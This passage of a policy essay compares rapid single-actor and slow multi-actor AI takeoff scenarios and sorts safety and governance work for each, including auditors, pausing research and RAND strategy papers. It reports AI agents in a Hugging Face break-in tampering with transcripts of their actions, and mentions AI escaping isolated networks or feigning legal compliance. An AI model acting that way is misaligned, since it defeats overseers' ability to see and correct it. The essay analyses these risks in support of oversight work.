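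The worst result might come from adopting the openness in AI 2040 without its shared limit on the speed of AI development. Open research and free access for dozens of companies are safe in that plan only because the limit holds everyone back. Without it, all of those companies could enter an intelligence explosion at about the same time, with no leader far enough ahead to stop and no agreement to make the others stop. Governments that want both openness and a limit should have the limit working before they help anyone catch up.

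## What work each scenario calls for

An agreement to slow AI down may take years to negotiate, and researchers, officials and foundations have to choose projects in the meantime. Some projects help mostly if takeoff is rapid and one actor becomes dominant, others help mostly if change is slow and involves many actors, and a few are about equally useful in both cases. The table sorts the main candidates by the scenario in which another year of work would probably do the most good.

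| Mainly the rapid single-actor case | Mainly the slow multi-actor case | Both |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research done in advance | Public institutions and income | A lower alignment tax |
| Oversight inside the leading companies | Competition policy | Limits on who commands AI systems |
| Ways to slow automated research at short notice | Safety among interacting AI systems | Defence against misuse |
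| | | Tools for checking that rivals keep an agreement |

Hardly anything in the first two columns is useless in the other case, and a few entries could reasonably move.

### Who will do the safety research

In 2021, JP Addison asked what to do about a slow takeoff with many actors and listed what had seemed sensible for a rapid one. The leading companies had to start caring about safety, so that they would use the best available alignment research when they got close to AGI. Researchers had to solve alignment as rigorously as possible, because there would be only one attempt. Addison was less sure about involving governments, since drawing attention to the power of AI might encourage them to nationalize the companies.

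Most of this looked different in a slow takeoff, where Addison's main worry became a race to the bottom. Companies would have more and more money to lose by being careful. Rigour would matter less if people had several attempts, and alignment might turn out to be easier. But private interests might capture governments, and AI propaganda might stop governments from working properly.

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked who would do the safety research in each scenario. In a rapid takeoff, the danger of an AI takeover never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so people who already worry about human extinction have to do most of the research. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI systems misbehave first, in many of the same ways as the dangerous ones would, and companies assign many people to the problem. Someone who worries about extinction should then look for the parts of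 the problem they will miss.

This changes which projects are worth doing now. For example, some researchers had proposed having AI systems argue against each other so that people could judge their answers better. Shlegeris came to think companies would obviously try the simple version of this, so the useful work was finding where such methods stop working.

Several readers doubted that companies would do the right kind of work. One imagined a self-driving car that behaves well because its engineers have added 1,001 patches, such as a slight preference for looking at street signs, none of which would help anyone align a different system. Another argued that companies fix the faults their customers can see. Facebook could stop favouring clickbait when users complained, but people in an echo chamber mostly like what they read. After years of such repairs, the remaining faults may be the hidden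 ones. Shlegeris replied that people do notice when a system's goals are slightly wrong, and that small disasters would make the larger danger more obvious.

Both sides can cite the break-in at Hugging Face. It alarmed many people who had not worried before, as Shlegeris expected. But Chan and colleagues note that the agents also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions, and that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee. So even if companies do a lot of safety research in a slow takeoff, research on deception may still need outside support.

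The break-in also shows that the number of people working on safety depends on more than how long takeoff lasts. The danger already looks more obvious than it did in 2022, even though takeoff has not happened yet. If a rapid takeoff began in 2027, developers would start with whatever they had learned from several years of misbehaving AI. That makes early alignment research somewhat less neglected in the rapid case than Shlegeris's argument implies.

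Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, told Addison that alignment research was a top priority in both cases. A hundred-year takeoff would leave enough time to do this research later, but a ten-year one might not, unless somebody quickly found a solution that was cheap and easy to understand. Even then, every important developer would have to accept it, and scientists took decades to accept evolution and plate tectonics.

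Byrnes also hoped that early research would show which of about a dozen approaches to AGI was safest, so that people could favour it before any approach came close to succeeding. This argument is weaker now that the companies have largely settled on their techniques.

Byrnes's best argument is that a low alignment tax, meaning the extra time and resources safety requires, helps a careful developer win a race with one winner, because some developers will accept the tax and others won't. Suppose a careful company is three months ahead on a two-year project. If safety adds 10 percent to the time, the delay is about ten weeks and the company still finishes first. If safety adds 25 percent, the delay is six months and the company probably loses.

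In a slow takeoff, safety measures have to be affordable for many developers. Suppose there are 20 developers and one careless one can do serious harm. If the measures are so cheap that each developer is 99 percent likely to pay for them, there is an 82 percent chance that all 20 will. If each is only 80 percent likely to pay, the chance is about 1 percent. Byrnes thought companies might all accept 1 percent more training time, but probably not 100 times as much computing power and three more years of tests. Addison doubted that a trillion-dollar company would give up even 10 percent of its budget without a lot of public pressure.

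A low alignment tax doesn't help with every danger in the slow case. Workers can lose their influence to AI that is safe for its owner, and making safe AI cheaper might speed up this loss.

### Preparing for an intelligence explosion

Chan and colleagues list in detail what governments could do before AI research begins to accelerate itself. Their three priorities are to see what is happening inside AI companies, to develop ways of steering or slowing the research, and to prepare society for the results. Since progress would outpace normal policymaking, governments would have to prepare these measures beforehand and activate them as evidence came in.

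Outsiders can see less and less of the AI development that matters. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. In interviews in 2025, 17 of 25 leading researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their most capable coding and research systems to themselves. They disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines", but nearly all favoured more transparency.

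Chan and colleagues would consider making companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending among human researchers, experiments and AI labour. Outsiders need the spending figures to estimate whether the feedback loop can sustain itself. Independent auditors could also work inside the companies, much as inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

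Oversight of this kind matters most in the rapid single-actor case, because an auditor may be the only outsider who knows that a takeoff has begun. In a slow takeoff, outsiders can learn a lot from the products companies sell and the jobs they cut. Auditors would also have many more companies to inspect, most of them less important than the single leader in the rapid case.

Governments could slow an explosion by limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period, or by requiring adequate safety measures before development continues. They could work with data centres on ways to pause particular AI research projects. They could also require companies to test and run some research systems on networks with no outside connection, so that the systems can't escape or send their own files elsewhere.

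A government could abuse these powers. Chan and colleagues warn that it might slow research at every company except a favoured one, which would help create a single dominant actor. A published limit that applied to all companies at the same level of capability would be harder to abuse than case-by-case orders, though an official would still have to decide which companies had reached that level.

Most of the measures have some use in both scenarios, but the reasons differ:

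| Measure | Rapid single-actor case | Slow multi-actor case |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports and auditors | May give the only outside warning | Help, but have many more companies to cover |
| Speed limits, isolated networks and ways to pause research | Could stop one project from pulling away | Have little effect unless most developers comply |
| Verification tools and incident sharing | Could prevent a secret race or an attack by mistake | Help many rivals keep an agreement |
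| Emergency plans | Have to exist before takeoff | Can improve after each crisis |
| AI tools for citizens, courts and legislatures | Have to be in use before anyone tries to seize power | Help people keep their influence for longer |
| Funding and prizes for safety research and useful applications | Pay off only if the results come in time | Can redirect an industry over several years |
| Medical defences | Need factories and stockpiles beforehand | Protect against a growing number of possible attackers |

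The paper also recommends war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. RAND already runs similar exercises, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*. In these exercises, a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants through a crisis that is also a sign of more powerful AI to come. Such games cost less than most of the other measures. They are especially useful for a rapid takeoff, because officials would have no time during the crisis to discover that nobody had the authority to act.

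### Who gives the orders, and who can attack

Rules about who may command AI systems can help prevent both a sudden coup and the gradual replacement of everyone who could refuse an illegal order. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to follow the law, publishing key information about how the government's systems should behave, and buying AI tools that help branches of government check one another. A legislature with its own capable AI could, for example, look for secret loyalties in the systems the army wants to buy. But these measures wouldn't stop a misaligned system that only pretended to follow the law, so they still depend on alignment research.

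Defence against misuse also belongs in the third column. In a rapid takeoff, attackers may acquire new abilities before anyone has prepared for them. In a slow one, more and more people get access to AI that can help them make a weapon, including people no government is watching.

The two main threats, cyberattacks and biological threats, need different defences. Chan and colleagues think cyberattacks and cyberdefence could speed up together, because both are mostly digital. Biological threats are harder to defend against, because a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

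Suppose designing a virus takes 20 weeks, and responding to it takes 20 weeks of vaccine design and 30 weeks of manufacturing and distribution. If AI makes all design ten times as fast, the attacker needs only 2 weeks, while the defender's time falls from 50 weeks to 32. Another factory would do more good than a better vaccine-design program, and since factories take years to build, work on them has to start before takeoff.

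### Work for the slow case

Taxes on AI companies could replace lost wages, but not the influence people had through their work. The slow case therefore calls for ways to preserve influence as well as income. For example, citizens might own AI company shares that politicians can't easily take away, or a law might reserve certain decisions for human juries and elected officials.

Income is also hard to separate from the other problems, because an unemployment office can't do much for people who no longer trust the government or can't rely on its computers. In another volume of *Infinite Potential*, RAND's series on life after AGI, Sytsma (2026) reports on 26 games about economic disruption. Participants had to consider what governments would need when social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might all collapse.

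This work matters less in a rapid takeoff, partly because people might be able to postpone it. Forethought asks which problems people can leave until they have aligned superintelligence to help. They can't leave problems that arise before then, or that they can solve only while a certain opportunity lasts. For example, people could probably wait a few months to design a good tax system, but they couldn't wait to make sure that ordinary people still have a say in the design.

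Governments want enough independent companies that none can dictate to the others, but more companies can make the race more dangerous. They also want rivals to cooperate on safety, which competition law may prevent. In the slow scenario, a sensible competition policy would therefore stop companies from buying up their rivals while explicitly allowing them to agree on safety standards. Courts usually take years to decide large competition cases, so this policy would be nearly useless once a rapid takeoff had started.

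Safety among interacting AI systems is the entry that least clearly belongs in the column, because it matters in both scenarios. Developers in a slow takeoff could reduce the risk of accidents between their systems by setting common rules and testing one another's systems in groups. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face all belonged to one company. A single actor running a million copies of its AI would also need to understand how they behave as a group, and would have less time to learn this.

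### Hedging and keeping options open

Planners who don't know which scenario is coming can hedge by spreading their effort to have some protection in each. They can also spend resources to keep options open, which is worthwhile if they will learn something useful before they have to choose.

The main reason to divide work between the two scenarios is that returns diminish, and uncertainty alone doesn't justify it. On the earlier estimates, another unit of specialized work is worth about 0.017 in the rapid single-actor case and 0.0053 in the slow multi-actor case. A general project, which helps in both cases, therefore has to be about 76 percent as effective in each as a specialized one to be worth more than a project aimed only at the rapid case. If the slow case will receive only 31 units of useful work instead of 100, the two cases deserve equal attention, and a general project has to be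 only half as effective.

A broad portfolio also makes it harder for an organization to focus. Suppose an organization has ten employees, and each programme takes the equivalent of two people just to follow the research and maintain contacts. Running one programme leaves eight people free to make progress, while running four leaves only two. A small organization gains little from spreading its work this way, because its work hardly changes how neglected a scenario is. It usually does better to specialize and let other organizations cover the rest. A national government can't rely on others to do that, so it has more reason to hedge.

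Option value is clearest in the debate about pacing. After many people called for preparations to slow AI down, Mowshowitz noted in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that people were debating both when slowing down would be prudent and whether to prepare for it at all. Someone can reasonably oppose slowing AI down today and still want the tools to slow it down later.

For example, suppose slowing AI costs society 10 units. It prevents 24 units of harm if AI research is about to run away, and otherwise achieves nothing. If there is a one-in-three chance of a runaway, slowing down now costs 10 to prevent an expected loss of 8, which is a bad bargain. But suppose a government can spend 1 unit on the ability to slow AI later, and will learn in time whether it needs to:

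expected gain = 1/3 × (24 − 10) − 1 = 3.7

If the evidence arrives in time in only half of the runaways, the gain falls to 1.3. If it arrives in time in fewer than about 21 percent of them, the tools are not worth building. An ability to slow AI is therefore worth much more to a government that can see inside the companies. The options are least reliable in a rapid takeoff, when people would most want to use them, because the evidence may come too late.

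RAND's 2026 "Freedom of Action" strategy applies this reasoning to the whole US government. According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*, RAND set out seven possible strategies, including American dominance, developing superintelligence jointly with China, a verifiable global halt, and destroying foreign AI programmes if necessary. The bleakest is to build self-sustaining settlements where some people could survive if everything else failed. RAND recommends spending money now to keep the government's options open.

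The best strategy depends on five uncertainties:

- how close AI is to becoming too dangerous to be worth its benefits
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist
- whether rivals can restrain themselves
- whether one actor can gain a decisive advantage
- whether a government can suppress other AI programmes

RAND recommends investing in AI safety and tools to preserve human agency, ways to monitor AI development and verify agreements, modernized security agencies, and help for citizens and companies responding to crises. The speed of takeoff isn't on this list, though it affects nearly every item.

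Clark, who works for the AI developer Anthropic, mainly concludes that keeping options open is expensive. He compares current American policy to spending everything on a faster engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes. Some options also undermine others. If American agencies practise destroying foreign AI programmes, for example, China will be less willing to develop AI jointly.

Other RAND papers look for steps that people with different forecasts could support. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) compare six broad strategies and identify several "no-regret" steps to begin with. Such steps are useful whatever happens, but they can be a mistake if something else would have been much more useful. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) name two things people need to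 benefit from AI: an environment in which humans and AI can coexist while humans keep real influence, and enough stability between competing powers to build it. The first is close to the main goal of slow-case work, and the second would prevent the kind of war a rapid takeoff might cause. If each depends on the other, as they argue, both scenarios need some work.

Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Feldman (2026) sort futures differently in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or stay limited and uneven, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing to the frontier. Two possible answers to each question give eight worlds.

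The right policy can reverse depending on how easily breakthroughs can be copied. Suppose superintelligence is possible and China is racing to build it. If breakthroughs are hard to copy, the United States might consider something like the Manhattan Project and tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them. If they are easy to copy, one national champion would provide little security, because rivals would soon have whatever it built. The government should then concentrate on protecting its computer networks, infrastructure and public health. Export controls would delay China for a while, but would be essentially useless if it had a good alternative to American chips.

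Some priorities apply in most of the worlds, including computing power, energy, basic research, skilled people, manufacturing, risk management and alliances. Much of this list would strengthen the United States without making AI safer. More chips and electricity could also bring a rapid takeoff closer, so investing in them may be a good hedge for one country but a bad one for everyone else. Sullivan and Feldman recognize that policy can change which world comes about, since tighter export controls make it harder for rivals to catch up. These controls also make a single dominant actor more likely.

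### Whether speed is the wrong question

Some people think the debate about takeoff speed is a distraction. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) says he is increasingly sceptical that discussions of AI safety should focus on self-improving AI. He observes that almost all those he hears in San Francisco or reads on technology blogs do so, with people arguing about whether it is near and whether to slow progress to prevent an intelligence explosion.

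The third column of the table supports this view. People need protection from engineered viruses and secret loyalties however long takeoff lasts. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Someone who accepts only the claims about where AI is heading still has good reason to work on nearly everything in that column.

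Speed makes more difference to the other two columns. If people knew that AI would improve steadily for 20 years, customers, journalists and ordinary regulators could discover much of what auditors inside the companies are meant to find. If people knew that a six-month takeoff would begin next year, starting a competition case or redesigning the pension system would make little sense. Speed also affects deadlines in the third column. A vaccine factory that takes four years to build would be an excellent investment if progress were slow, but it would be finished too late to help in a fast takeoff.

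The debate about speed neglects the number of actors, which matters for preventing coups and for competition policy. For example, planners who focus on speed could go years without deciding who should be allowed to give orders to an automated army.

But even some people who doubt an explosion want policy to focus on self-improvement. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks AI could take over every well-defined task in most office jobs without causing a sudden jump in progress. People would still do the essential but hard-to-specify work between the tasks. Narayanan welcomes this human bottleneck because it gives people enough chances to oversee the process. Fully autonomous self-improvement would remove the bottleneck, so he argues that regulators should focus on this kind of self-improvement instead of on computing power or superintelligence.

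Narayanan and Chan's group could therefore both support a rule that people must remain involved whenever AI builds its successor. If Narayanan is right about intelligence explosions, the rule would change very little, since the work needs people anyway. If Chan's group is right to worry, companies could go much faster by breaking the rule, and someone would have to be inside the company to notice.
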